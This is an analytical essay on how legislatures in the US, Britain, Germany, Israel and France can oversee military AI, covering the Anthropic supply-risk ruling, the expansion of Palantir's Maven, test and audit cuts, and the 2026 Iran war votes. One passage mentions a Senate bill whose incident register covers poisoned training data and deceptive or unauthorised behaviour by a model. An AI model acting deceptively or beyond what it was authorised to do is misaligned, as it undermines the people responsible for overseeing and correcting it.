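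Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read words such as "sabotage" in the 2018 law as requiring deceptive or subversive acts, while Anthropic had enforced its terms openly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes her warning that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, also criticises the ruling for creating uncertainty for contractors. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer had told the judges in May that a government unhappy with a model could choose not to buy it.

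On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by late November, so the exclusion remained in force.

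Congress had not legislated on whether software should be allowed to kill without supervision, or on how far the government may use AI to watch Americans. The judges were therefore interpreting procurement laws that Congress had written to guard against sabotage, and neither court had to decide either question.

### Who should set the limits

If the government decides, officials who answer to an elected president set the limits, which is an advantage over leaving them to a company's board. But voters choose a president on many issues at once, and they can't judge uses of AI that the Pentagon keeps secret. Government lawyers are also the first to decide whether a use is lawful, as they were when the Obama administration concluded that its operations in Libya were not hostilities. The limits are unlikely to last, too. Hegseth told officials to bring all the Pentagon's AI guidance into line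 with a six-page memo, and his successor could reverse it just as quickly.

If the supplier's terms bind, unelected people set the limits. Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" is therefore fair, although Anthropic was declining to sell a service for certain uses, not giving orders to soldiers. The bigger weakness is that such terms don't last. A contract binds one supplier for a few years, and the supplier may relax its terms to win the next one. A buyer with other suppliers can also end the deal, as the Pentagon did. Anthropic's refusal probably did more good as a warning than as a limit, since it made a private negotiation public shortly before senators began introducing their bills on military AI.

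A limit set by Congress binds the Pentagon and every supplier. Members have to vote on it in public, and it stays in force under the next secretary unless Congress repeals it. It would also be compatible with Hegseth's own contracts, because a use that Congress has banned is not lawful. Anthropic would not have needed its clause on autonomous warfare if a statute had imposed the same limit, and the Pentagon could hardly have punished the company for insisting that the statute be followed.

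Legislation is the most legitimate and durable of the three answers, but it is hard to pass. The Senate committee's text on human responsibility was still not law in early December 2026. Until Congress acts, the choice in practice is between the Pentagon's terms and the supplier's, and the Pentagon has much more bargaining power.

### How much delay legislatures cause

The argument from speed is weaker if most of the delay comes from outside the legislature, and in the United States much of it comes from the Pentagon. The Pentagon has taken almost three years to go from identifying a capability gap to choosing a solution, according to the House committee's Democrats, who say the 2026 reforms should cut this to as little as three months. They were arguing for reform, so the first figure may be too high. A Pentagon agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it.

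Officials can also be slow to use the freedom that Congress gives them. Some provisions of the 2026 law take effect only after officials rewrite regulations, which can take two to four years or longer, according to *FY 2026 NDAA*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In July 2026 Field reported that lawmakers worried the Pentagon had not taken advantage of its existing flexible powers. Suppliers can be late too. Rheinmetall was not ready for the first round of German attack drone contracts, which the Bundestag's budget committee handled within weeks.

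Legislatures sometimes cause long delays. The SPD held up Germany's armed drones for nearly five years. Congress seldom passes the yearly budget on time, and the Pentagon generally cannot start new programmes on the temporary funding that fills the gap. Start-ups and officials blame rigid budget cycles for driving out small companies, according to GovCIO Media's *NDAA Ushers in Procurement Reforms to Break Pentagon Stovepipes*. A late budget could easily hurt a young company waiting for its first order more than any rule about AI would.

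Late budgets are a different problem from the controls Congress has placed on military AI. A yearly report on autonomous weapons does not hold up a purchase. A rule requiring an operator's approval for each strike would slow only forces that wanted to strike without it, and a minimum time for checking targets would slow strikes intentionally. Congress can also use the law to speed up approvals. The 2026 law sets deadlines for officials who approve the security of cloud software, according to the Congressional Research Service.

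Rules of this kind do not break unity of command either. Officers already fight under rules of engagement that their superiors wrote before the operation began, and a statute would be one more rule set in advance. Unity of command would be a strong argument against letting a committee approve individual strikes, but none of the main bills before Congress in 2026 proposed that.

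## Whether legislators can know what has been adopted

The arguments for consent, legal rules and inquiry all assume that legislators can find out what the armed forces are using. This is often doubtful with military AI, because officials classify much of it and suppliers keep the details to themselves. The software also changes after a committee has looked at it, some models are hard even for their makers to explain, and parliaments employ few people who could assess them.

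### Secrecy and the double black box

Even a list of systems can be hard to get. In 2019 the Pentagon disclosed that no weapon had ever needed the senior review in Directive 3000.09. When asked again in 2023, officials declined to comment on individual weapons. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a Brennan Center for Justice report, says that the military's AI inventories are secret, although its unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 AI projects by 2023. In 2024 the Biden administration told national security agencies to keep an inventory of their high-impact uses of AI, but did not require them to show it to Congress. Congress has since demanded reports on autonomous weapons, but not on software that proposes targets.

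Giving some members clearances and private briefings is a familiar partial remedy for secrecy, but it would not help them much in understanding the models themselves. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, calls the combination of secrecy and opaque AI a "double black box", a phrase explained in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* and in Deeks's 2025 book of the same name. The first box is national security decision-making, which classification hides from outsiders. The second is the AI, because users and even programmers generally cannot tell how a model reached its recommendation.

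Deeks argues that this makes it harder for members to answer their usual questions: whether an operation was lawful, whether the advice behind it was sound, who was at fault if it went wrong, and how officials justify it. A committee can ask a human analyst why a building went on the target list, but an engineer can often show what data went into a model and what score came out without being able to explain the score.

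The problem of opaque models is easy to exaggerate. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown how often they help and harm. A committee can likewise learn how often a model is wrong without understanding how it works, and software can keep better records than a tired analyst. But an error rate holds only for conditions like those of the test, as Maven's poor results in snow showed. The models' opacity is therefore a reason to test them more and to show members the results.

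### What suppliers keep to themselves

Toh and Ayoub think commercial secrecy adds a third black box. In 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys technology from commercial companies for the Pentagon, reviewed how its suppliers were following its responsible AI guidelines. Companies had tended to leave sensitive information, and sometimes basic details of how their algorithms worked, off the required worksheets. The review found that the Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to check and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". The unit took the guidelines off its website in 2025.

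Trade secrets are a weaker barrier for Congress than for the public. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold commercial information from citizens, but not from Congress, and a committee can subpoena documents. The greater difficulty is that the Pentagon may not have the information a committee needs. In September 2025 an Army memo described "critical deficiencies" in a battlefield communications system from Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and others. The Army could not control what users saw or did in the system, which the memo attributed to its "black box" nature. The Army says it dealt with the problems immediately.

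The form of a contract can also hide information from legislators. The Pentagon often buys prototypes through "other transactions", flexible agreements exempt from much of procurement law. Spending on them rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. About half of the agreements go to groups of companies that bid together. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded that this limits what Congress can learn about who receives the awards and which technologies the money supports.

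### A missile and a targeting platform

Congress receives information about a major missile at several points without having to ask for it. For example, the PAC-3, an interceptor fired by the Patriot air defence system, has its own line in the Army's budget. Each year the Army states how many missiles it wants and at what price, and Congress votes on that line by name. The Congressional Research Service publishes tables of what the Pentagon requested and what Congress provided for selected programmes. If the Army wants to move a large sum into a line during the year, it normally asks the defence committees first. A major weapon cannot go into full production until the Pentagon's operational test office has reported on it to Congress. Under a 1982 law known as Nunn-McCurdy, the Pentagon must also notify Congress if the unit cost of a major weapon rises at least 15 per cent above its baseline.

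The Pentagon awarded Palantir the main contract for the Maven Smart System without competition, and a 2025 modification raised the contract's ceiling by 166 per cent after one year, according to the contract record on HigherGov, a procurement database.

The table lists the main steps. The early user numbers come from *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) and *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (DefenseScoop, 2025). *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027* (Jamison, 2026) and *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (U.S. Marine Corps, 2025) cover the two other 2025 contracts. CSIS describes the events of early 2026, and *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) gives the latest user count.

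| Date | What changed | How a legislator could find out |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Contract for up to $480m, for thousands of users at five commands | Public contract announcement |
| November 2024 | Palantir and Anthropic agree to bring Claude to classified networks | Company announcement |
| May 2025 | Ceiling rises to $1.275bn; more than 20,000 users | One-paragraph announcement, the day after the award |
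| Summer 2025 | Army merges 75 Palantir contracts into one worth up to $10bn, which also covers Maven licences | Public contract announcement |
| September 2025 | Separate licence opens Maven to all Marines | Press release |
| March 2026 | Deputy defence secretary orders a permanent programme under the Pentagon's AI office | Internal memo, then press reports |
| Spring 2026 | Pentagon requests $2.3bn for Maven and a related platform, the Joint Fires Network | Budget request that needs a vote |
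| September 2026 | More than 100,000 users | Remarks at a conference |

Congress had approved all the money, but mostly within larger sums for the Army and the Pentagon's AI office. The 2027 request was the only one of these steps in which members were asked to vote on Maven by name, and the $2.3 billion also covers a second platform.

The 2025 increase was made openly and committed no money by itself. A ceiling is the most that officials may order, and by September 2025 they had committed about $329 million, roughly a quarter of it. "No acquisition decisions have been made," an Army official told DefenseScoop. The Pentagon could fairly say there was little to report, but the higher ceiling lets officials order much more from the same supplier without a new contract. The Pentagon referred DefenseScoop's questions to the Army, which sent some of them back. In Germany, a change of this size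 would have gone to the budget committee, which cut similar ceilings for attack drones in February 2026.

Specialists also find the growth hard to follow. CSIS says that work on the platform was added to this contract in autumn 2025, but the contract record lists the platform from the start. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, Croxton (2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, so a member following one of those may have seen it disappear. Edwards (2026) writes in *Cameron Stanley* that Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting.

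Changes of model are even harder to trace. Claude powered Maven's language functions until the Pentagon excluded Anthropic in 2026. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google then agreed to supply classified networks, but CSIS could not establish which of their models would go into Maven. A member who asked about the reliability of Maven's language model in January would have had to ask again by the summer.

Legislators also learn little about what has been adopted from the supplier's name alone. In August 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, told officials in a memo to find up to $244 million for Palantir's services through March 2027. He described the work as finding delays in munitions production but did not say which programmes the money would support. Defense One (2026) found no mention of specific contracts in the memo, and Pentagon officials would not answer all the questions about it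 (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*, 2026).

The law requires someone to inform Congress about a missile at several points, but it set almost no such requirements for Maven. Even so, missiles also get unannounced software updates, and Congress has lost track of the cost of many conventional weapons.

### Auditors in three countries

Auditors can give parliaments information independently of ministries. Drone Wars' *Military AI Audit* summarises GAO's February 2022 study of AI for warfighting, which is now mainly of historical interest. The Pentagon had counted 685 AI projects by April 2021 but could not estimate what they cost. The count left out classified projects and those funded from operations and maintenance budgets. Armed forces often pay for software subscriptions from those budgets, so the count could easily miss a platform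 bought by the licence. Most of the warfighting AI identified was still in research and development.

GAO's later reports were more pointed. In 2022 it also told the Pentagon to improve its inventory, and in 2023 to write department-wide guidance on buying AI. In April 2025 it reported that the Pentagon still had no framework for Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, of which Maven is a central part, and was not tracking progress towards concrete goals. That December, Congress limited spending on the programme to address the same gaps. GAO's recommendations don't bind the Pentagon, so a spending limit is probably the best way to give them force.

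Britain's National Audit Office also has wide access to official papers, and the Commons Public Accounts Committee questions civil servants about its findings. By law, the office may not question the merits of government policy, so it could ask whether the Palantir agreement was good value but not whether software should propose targets. Drone Wars complained in 2022 that the office had given military AI little or no attention. Later that year the office reviewed the Ministry of Defence's digital strategy and found a shortage of skilled staff, and in 2024 it examined AI across government. It does not seem to have published an audit of AI in targeting.

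Neither does Germany's federal audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, although it is closer to the decisions because it advises the Bundestag's budget committee. Its members have the independence of judges. Its work on defence mostly concerns cost, delay and waste, and the committee often discusses a report before the public can read it.

Any soldier can write to the Bundestag's commissioner for the armed forces without going through a superior, and the commissioner can visit units unannounced and ask for files. The commissioner's yearly reports deal mainly with staffing, equipment, barracks and the treatment of soldiers, and none appears to contain a substantial finding on targeting software. Even so, the commissioner may be the most promising of the European sources, because an operator who thinks that a system keeps proposing bad targets, or that there is never time to check them, can report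 it directly. Britain legislated for a similar commissioner in 2025, but with a remit centred on welfare.

### Why the reports depend on testers

Auditors mostly rely on records made by others. GAO does not test missiles or targeting models itself, so if nobody has tested a system, it has no results to review. In most countries the testers work for the ministry that wants the weapon. Bundestag members knew how the Helsing and Stark drones had performed in trials only because armed forces had run those trials.

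Congress tried to deal with this conflict in 1983 by creating the post of director of operational test and evaluation. The director works inside the Pentagon but needs Senate confirmation and reports to Congress as well as to the secretary of defense. The office checks whether weapons work when ordinary soldiers use them in realistic conditions.

In 2021 the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality goggles. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2022 that officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would accept them. At a hearing in 2023, Representative Robert Wittman disclosed that most soldiers who tried the goggles had reported at least one physical impairment. The Army had spent about $1.5 billion by then, so the warning came late, but it let members argue from evidence rather than from the supplier's claims.

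The office is now much weaker. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to drop any work that the law did not require and to cut its civilian staff, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Toh and Ayoub report that he halved the staff and ended all contractor support while the office was overseeing 268 weapons systems. The president's budget for 2027 would cut its funding by two-thirds, although Congress can refuse. GAO found that, because of the reductions, weapons were reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability (Scanlon, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026). In August the Pentagon also stopped publishing test reports (Terrill, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). The Pentagon says the cuts to the office will save money.

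Undocumented faults are a particular problem for oversight. A cleared member can still ask to see a fault that testers found and the Pentagon classified, but no committee can find a fault in the files if nobody recorded it. These cuts also undermine the Senate committee's plan to have the same office check autonomous systems.

Suppliers could do the testing, but they have an interest in the results. The Pentagon has already relied on Scale AI, which sells it language models, to develop a framework for testing such models. Some industry leaders want "more mature vendors" to certify their own software.

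### Oversight behind closed doors

A government that cannot publish its test results can still show them to a few legislators in private. The Pentagon already must tell the defence committees about certain sensitive operations, including offensive cyber operations, within 48 hours. Members can also ask for classified briefings on any programme.

Oversight conducted in private can be very detailed. From about 2010, staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee visited the CIA every month to examine records of individual drone strikes, including video. A committee could study a sample of AI-assisted strikes in the same way, by comparing what the software proposed with what the officer checked and what the bomb hit.

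The same case shows the method's weakness. In 2013 the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, said that the strikes had typically killed fewer than ten civilians a year. Groups that counted deaths from press reports had much higher figures for some years. Outsiders could not judge who was right, because the committee could not publish its evidence. Members meeting behind closed doors also have to know which questions to ask, and they cannot easily ask an independent engineer whether the answers make sense.

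Israel relies more on closed-door oversight than the United States does. The Knesset's Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee does its most sensitive work, on matters such as intelligence, in secret subcommittees. Some of its members also sit on a joint committee that approves the defence budget in detail, also in private. In principle, this gives a small group of legislators better access than most of their European counterparts have.

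According to press reports that Toh and Ayoub cite, the Israeli army used a system called Lavender in Gaza to score people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Another system, Gospel, compared phone intercepts, satellite images and other intelligence to help locate suspects. The army acknowledges that it uses "modern data technologies" to find potential targets, and says that analysts check the results against other sources. Media investigations found that some analysts relied on one piece of human intelligence instead of the customary two, and that others accepted recommendations without corroboration.

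Outsiders can therefore establish that such tools existed and that the army and people who spoke to journalists gave conflicting accounts of the checks, but not how often the software was wrong or how many strikes began with its recommendations. The committee's record on these systems is largely secret, so outsiders also cannot tell whether members learned about them before the press did, asked for error rates or demanded changes. Members may have acted without publishing a finding, but there is no evidence that their oversight worked.

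There is a reasonable case for keeping a system's indicators secret. Lavender reportedly used indicators such as how often a person changed phones, and anyone who knew them could avoid displaying them. That case does not extend to an overall error rate or the number of recommendations that analysts rejected, from which an enemy would learn very little.

Closed committees are also more exposed to party pressure, because a chair who loses the post cannot easily explain to the public what is at stake. In July 2025 the governing Likud party replaced the Knesset committee's chair, Yuli Edelstein, after a dispute over drafting ultra-Orthodox men. The dispute was not about AI, but any successor would have seen that a chair could lose the post in a dispute with the party.

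### Ways to tell legislators more

The most direct remedy is a duty to notify legislators before a system goes into use. Kirsten Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would require the Pentagon to give the two armed services committees 15 days' notice before it first deploys a category of high-consequence AI, such as software that recommends targets for lethal operations. The notice would cover the system's purpose, test results and known limits, and the people accountable for it. In extraordinary circumstances, the Pentagon could send the notice up to 48 hours after deployment.

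The bill has not become law, and as worded, it would miss much of Maven's growth. It would require notice when the Pentagon first deploys a category of AI, so the Pentagon might not have to report a new model or another 50,000 users in the same category. The drafters could fix this by also requiring notice when the Pentagon replaces the underlying model or when use grows beyond a stated level.

Members could use incident registers to learn what happens after deployment, and the Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence law includes one. How much they learn would depend on what counts as an incident. Gillibrand's bill lists the theft of a model, poisoned training data, and deceptive or unauthorised behaviour by a model. It does not expressly list software that identifies the wrong building, although the secretary could choose to include such cases. A register built on this definition would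 be useful for security, but Congress would learn little from it about targeting.

ARI, an American advocacy group on AI policy, wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. Suppliers would have to provide a standard "model card" describing their tests, the training data, the known ways the model fails and the uses it suits. Members of Congress could then compare products without reading code. Worksheets used by the Defense Innovation Unit to collect similar information were returned incomplete, so the Pentagon would have to refuse payment for an incomplete card. Each major update would also need a new card.

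Contract disclosure would be the easiest reform, because the information already exists. Congress could copy the idea behind Nunn-McCurdy and require a written explanation whenever the ceiling of a software contract rises by, say, half. The explanation would name the users, the purposes and the AI models involved, with a classified annex if necessary. The 2025 Maven increase was more than three times that threshold. Toh and Ayoub also recommend unclassified summaries of the Pentagon's AI inventory, which would help members who do not sit on the defence committees.

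Deeks would go further, with a law for high-risk AI modelled on the one for covert action, under which the president must approve an operation in writing and inform the intelligence committees. If Congress does not pass such a law, Deeks says it should at least require reports on national security AI. An approval law would suit a small number of very dangerous uses. It would suit Maven less well, since a president could approve the platform once and never review it again.

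These papers will not help much if nobody in the legislature can read them critically. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, saving roughly $20 million a year, and Toh and Ayoub argue that members have since relied on experts from industry. The Bundestag kept its technology assessment office, which published a long study of autonomous weapons in 2020. Deeks suggests a joint congressional committee on AI with a permanent staff. Hiring a few engineers with security clearances for the existing defence committees would be quicker. The engineers could ask for the test data behind a briefing and notice when this year's report covers a different model from last year's.

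## Whether parliamentary powers work during a fast war: Iran, 2026

A legislature may know what software its forces use and still be unable to influence a fast war. The best test so far is the war on Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. American officers used AI to help find and process targets, and the heaviest bombing ended within about six weeks. By mid-July Congress had held more than ten votes on stopping the war, and in early December the two sides were still exchanging strikes.

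### The pace of the bombing

Just Security brings together the main published figures, which come from different sources and count different things.

| Figure | Average pace | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours | One every 86 seconds | Targets that American forces reportedly selected on the first day |
| About 2,000 targets in 96 hours | One every 3 minutes | Strikes to which Maven and the chatbot Grok contributed, according to a Pentagon official's sworn statement |
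| 17,000 targets over 40 days | One every 3½ minutes | American and Israeli strikes, as counted by the monitoring group Airwars |

Airwars called the pace "near unprecedented in modern conflict". The first day was probably much busier than the average. Air forces usually prepare target lists long before a war, and American forces had been gathering in the region for weeks. If officers had chosen most of the first day's targets in advance, they had time to check them, and Congress had time to ask how they were doing it. If they chose many of them that day, as the word "selected" suggests, they had very little time to check them and an outside check was impossible.

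Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, confirmed that they were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" in the war. American commanders say these tools let them act faster. A 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson reports that American forces had used the Maven platform for targeting since at least the 2019 operation that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi.

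Nobody outside the armed forces can say how much of the pace was due to AI, and Just Security does not think the available evidence can settle the question. Two large air forces were bombing at once, and Israel had already badly damaged Iran's air defences in 2024 and 2025. The reported tenfold rise in the number of targets American forces could process in a day suggests a large role for Maven, but it doesn't show how many targets the software proposed first. The Pentagon has not published that number, how many proposals officers rejected, or how long they spent on each.

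### What Congress did, vote by vote

Congress started with its weakest tools. Officials briefed members behind closed doors in the first days of the war. In March House Democrats wrote to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, asking whether AI had helped to choose targets, including the school at Minab. Members also questioned him about the war at the spring hearings on the Pentagon's budget. The briefings gave members nothing to decide, and Hegseth could ignore a letter from the minority party. Committees can compel answers by subpoena, but Republicans controlled the committees and most of them supported the war.

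The votes were a more serious attempt to stop the war.

| Date in 2026 | What Congress did | Legal effect | What happened in the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week of March | Both houses rejected resolutions to stop the war | None | Heavy bombing continued until a ceasefire in April |
| Early June | The House adopted a resolution to end the war | None on its own | The two governments agreed a memorandum on peace talks later that month |
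| 23 June | The Senate adopted the same resolution, 50–48 | None that a court would be likely to enforce | American strikes resumed in July |
| 14 July | The Senate voted 50–46 to take up the defence bill, short of the 60 votes it needed | Delayed next year's defence policy | Strikes continued |
| 22 July | The House passed its own defence bill, 216–212, and a budget blueprint that included money for the war | Neither was law | Strikes continued |
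| 23 July | The House voted 214–208 to halt the war, and the Senate rejected a similar measure, 47–49 | None | Strikes continued |
| 24 September | The Senate rejected another resolution, 49–50 | None | Strikes continued, but below the intensity of the spring |

Opposition in Congress peaked in June, when the Senate joined the House in passing a resolution that directed the president to withdraw forces from the war with Iran. *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution* (DeCamp, 2026) describes it as a concurrent resolution, which the two houses pass without sending it to the president. Both houses had also passed resolutions on Yemen and Iran in Trump's first term, but those went to him and he vetoed them. *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026) is therefore too broad in calling the June vote the first time since 1973 that both houses had passed a resolution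 directing a president to withdraw forces from hostilities.

Opponents of the war could pass a concurrent resolution without facing a veto, but since the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling such a resolution has almost certainly not been binding. A joint resolution would have been binding, but overriding a veto would have required two-thirds of the members voting in each house. Supporters were 16 votes short of that in the June Senate vote and 68 short in the House on 23 July.

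Trump called the first House vote "unpatriotic" and "meaningless", according to the Associated Press' *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026). "Meaningless" was roughly right in law. The White House told members in July that such resolutions lacked the force of law and that the president had the constitutional authority to defend Americans from Iran. The memorandum on peace talks preceded the Senate's June vote, so the vote could not have caused it. The resolution did not prevent new strikes when the ceasefire collapsed in July.

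The September Senate vote, the last on record that year, was the closest defeat. Four Republicans supported the resolution, one more than before, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support* (2026). One Democrat voted against it and another was absent. DeCamp notes that the absent senator's vote would only have produced a tie, which Vice President JD Vance could have broken in the president's favour.

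Voters may have had more influence than any of these votes. After his party lost heavily in the November midterm elections, Trump said renewed American attacks were "highly unlikely" if Tehran made progress in talks (Salem, 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*). But by early December the talks had stalled. The United States was still enforcing a naval blockade of Iranian ports (ABC News, 2026, *Iran live updates*), but the fighting had not returned to its early intensity.

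### Why the sixty-day limit did not end the war

The 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution, counted from the report due 48 hours after the first strikes, ran out on 1 May, about three weeks after the heaviest bombing ended. At the average pace that Airwars recorded, 60 days would be enough to strike about 25,000 targets. The limit seemed short to members of Congress in 1973, who were thinking of Vietnam, where the war built up over years, but it is long for a modern air campaign.

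The limit did not work after 1 May either. The administration argued that the April ceasefire had stopped the clock, although American ships were enforcing the blockade and American aircraft struck Iran again on 7 May. The argument has some basis, since the law covers hostilities and a real ceasefire ends them. But it is weak while a blockade is in force, because lawyers generally regard a blockade as an act of war.

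On 13 July the White House formally notified Congress that it had resumed bombing. If that notice started a new 60-day period, the period ended on 11 September, and Congress had still not authorised the war. A president who can restart the 60 days after each pause could fight for years in short campaigns. Faster targeting makes this easier because forces can hit more targets in each campaign.

### Money already in hand

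Senate Democrats then turned to the defence bill, refusing to vote to fund the Pentagon unless Congress restricted the war, according to Miller (2026), in *Democrats block $1 trillion annual defense bill*. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, said the bill could not become "a permission slip", quoted in ABC News' *Senate Democrats block $1 trillion defense bill in protest over Iran war* (2026).

Senate Democrats, who were protesting against the war, had enough votes to block the bill because the Senate needs 60 votes to take one up. But the bill sets policy and authorises spending for the next year, so blocking it could not ground any aircraft in July. It did delay other parts of the bill, including a pay rise for troops and the Senate committee's rules on human responsibility for AI weapons, which several of the Democrats had written.

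Refusing new money would also have taken months to affect the campaign, because the Pentagon already had enough to keep fighting. The Pentagon put the war's cost at $37.5 billion by the House vote in July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US House passes $1 trillion defense bill despite Iran, Israel concerns*. That is about 4 per cent of a yearly budget of roughly $900 billion. Republicans had also given the Pentagon an extra $150 billion in 2025, and some members said the department had not spent or fully accounted for all of it.

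In June the administration asked for $87 billion in supplemental funding for the Iran war. On 22 July the House passed a blueprint for a separate budget bill that would include war funding (McDaniel, 2026, *House passes Pentagon funding bill and a blueprint to unlock new dollars*). Such a bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, so Democrats could not have blocked it there as they had blocked the defence bill. On 23 July the House voted to halt the war.

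Even ordinary budget delays did not restrain the campaign. In mid-November, six weeks into the new fiscal year, the Senate Appropriations Committee had still not approved its draft of *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026). When Congress is late, it normally passes temporary funding at roughly the previous level, which lets a war already under way continue.

Congress has ended American military operations by banning spending on them. In the summer of 1973 it banned spending on combat in and around Indochina after 15 August, and the bombing of Cambodia stopped on that date. In 1993 it cut off funds for most of the Somalia mission from the end of the following March, and the troops left on time. Both bans applied to money the forces already had, and both were part of laws that the president signed. Nixon vetoed an earlier version of the 1973 ban, then accepted a compromise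 because he needed the spending bills. Senators attempted something similar when they tried to limit money for Iran through the December defence package.

### Allied parliaments and the use of bases

Britain, France and Germany did not take part in the opening attack, so their parliaments had no strikes to approve. Their governments still had to decide about bases, air defence and other support, and the rules on consulting parliament cover such decisions poorly.

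On 1 March, the second day of the war, the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, agreed to let American forces use British bases to strike Iranian missile sites, which he described as a limited defensive purpose. MPs could question him when he made a statement to the Commons the next day, but the permission was already in force. The convention of consulting the Commons concerns the commitment of British forces, and ministers can reasonably say that allowing the use of bases is different. The difference is small from Iran's point of view, however, and lending bases may well make a country a target.

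The British convention also has an exception for emergencies, which would probably have covered a decision made on Sunday 1 March, while Iranian missiles were falling on Britain's partners in the Gulf. The emergency seems a weaker reason for not holding a vote a week later. The German Act requires a vote without delay after an emergency deployment, but the British convention has no such rule.

German law has the same gap. The Parliamentary Participation Act applies to German armed forces, so the Bundestag does not vote on what Americans do from Ramstein, the US air base that relays signals to American drones. In July 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint by two Yemenis who wanted Germany to do more about the base after an American drone strike killed their relatives. The German government kept its forces out of the opening campaign against Iran, so it did not need to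 ask for a Bundestag mandate. Members who wanted to restrict American operations would have had to press ministers to act.

Under Article 35 of the French constitution, whether Parliament votes on an operation depends largely on how ministers describe it. France has a base in Abu Dhabi and a defence agreement with the United Arab Emirates, which Iran attacked during the war. If French pilots shoot down drones there, ministers could describe the flights as routine support for a partner, and the vote that Parliament holds after four months might never be required. Even if ministers had treated the flights as an intervention from the first day of the war, the vote would have come at the end of June, long after the April ceasefire.

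Spain's government gave the firmest allied refusal, barring American forces from using the shared bases at Rota and Morón for the attack. Ministers made this decision, and it shows that a host country can refuse quickly enough to matter. A parliament that wanted a share in such decisions could ask for a rule requiring its approval, within a short deadline, before bases are used for attacks.

### The case for control before a war starts

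A legislature can't vote on 425 targets a day, and the Iran campaign suggests that it can't easily vote on the war in time either. Members who want to affect how their forces fight have to act before the fighting starts. They can refuse or limit a purchase, write rules for using the software, approve certain kinds of operation in advance, and set limits that take effect automatically.

The argument for rules is strongest where they place little burden on the forces. Requiring at least thirty minutes' review of each planned target, for example, would have occupied about 21 officers at any moment on the first day, and about nine on average over the forty days. Such a rule would have slowed the campaign little, if at all. No such rule existed, and none of the Senate bills of 2026 would have created one. Just Security lists the pace and scale of AI-enabled operations among the subjects that the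 bills leave out, and adds that the US military tends to resist restrictions on either.

The administration could object that an early vote on the war itself would have warned Iran. The opening strikes killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, along with senior officials and commanders, and a public debate the week before might have sent them into hiding. This is a real drawback of requiring prior consent, although the American build-up was public and Iran had plenty of warning that an attack was possible. The objection does not apply to rules on how officers check targets, because Congress can debate those years in advance without revealing any plan.

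Advance approval of certain operations could also deal with surprise attacks on allies or ships. Congress might authorise the forces to shoot down missiles and drones aimed at shipping in the Gulf for as long as the threat lasts, and require a separate vote for attacks on Iranian territory. The Navy could then respond within seconds. The dispute would be about where defence ends, since a commander could argue that the best way to stop a missile is to bomb its launcher. Starmer used this reasoning when he drew the line for British bases.

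Automatic limits work even when Congress is divided, but the 60-day limit shows how carefully members would have to write them. A better version could define hostilities to include blockades and remote strikes, ban spending after the deadline, and say that a pause of less than, say, six months does not reset the clock. The case for a shorter deadline is weaker, because an enemy could try to hold out until it passed, and a commander who expected to lose authority on day 30 would have a reason to hit as many targets as possible before then.

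### Early approval as a blank cheque

The main objection to moving control earlier is that members would be approving things they cannot foresee. The standard American example is the authorisation of force that Congress passed three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with one vote against it in the House. It covered those responsible for the attacks and those who had harboured them, and it had no end date. Presidents later relied on it in countries such as Yemen, Somalia and Syria, sometimes against groups that did not exist in 2001.

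Some Democrats feared that voting for a defence bill could have a similar effect, even though the bill covered matters such as military pay and authorised no war. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said that members backing "anything in the defense area" were "de facto supporting this war", according to Lee. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, called the bill "a referendum on the Iran war" in CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). By the same reasoning, a vote to buy Maven could easily look like consent to everything the forces later do with it.

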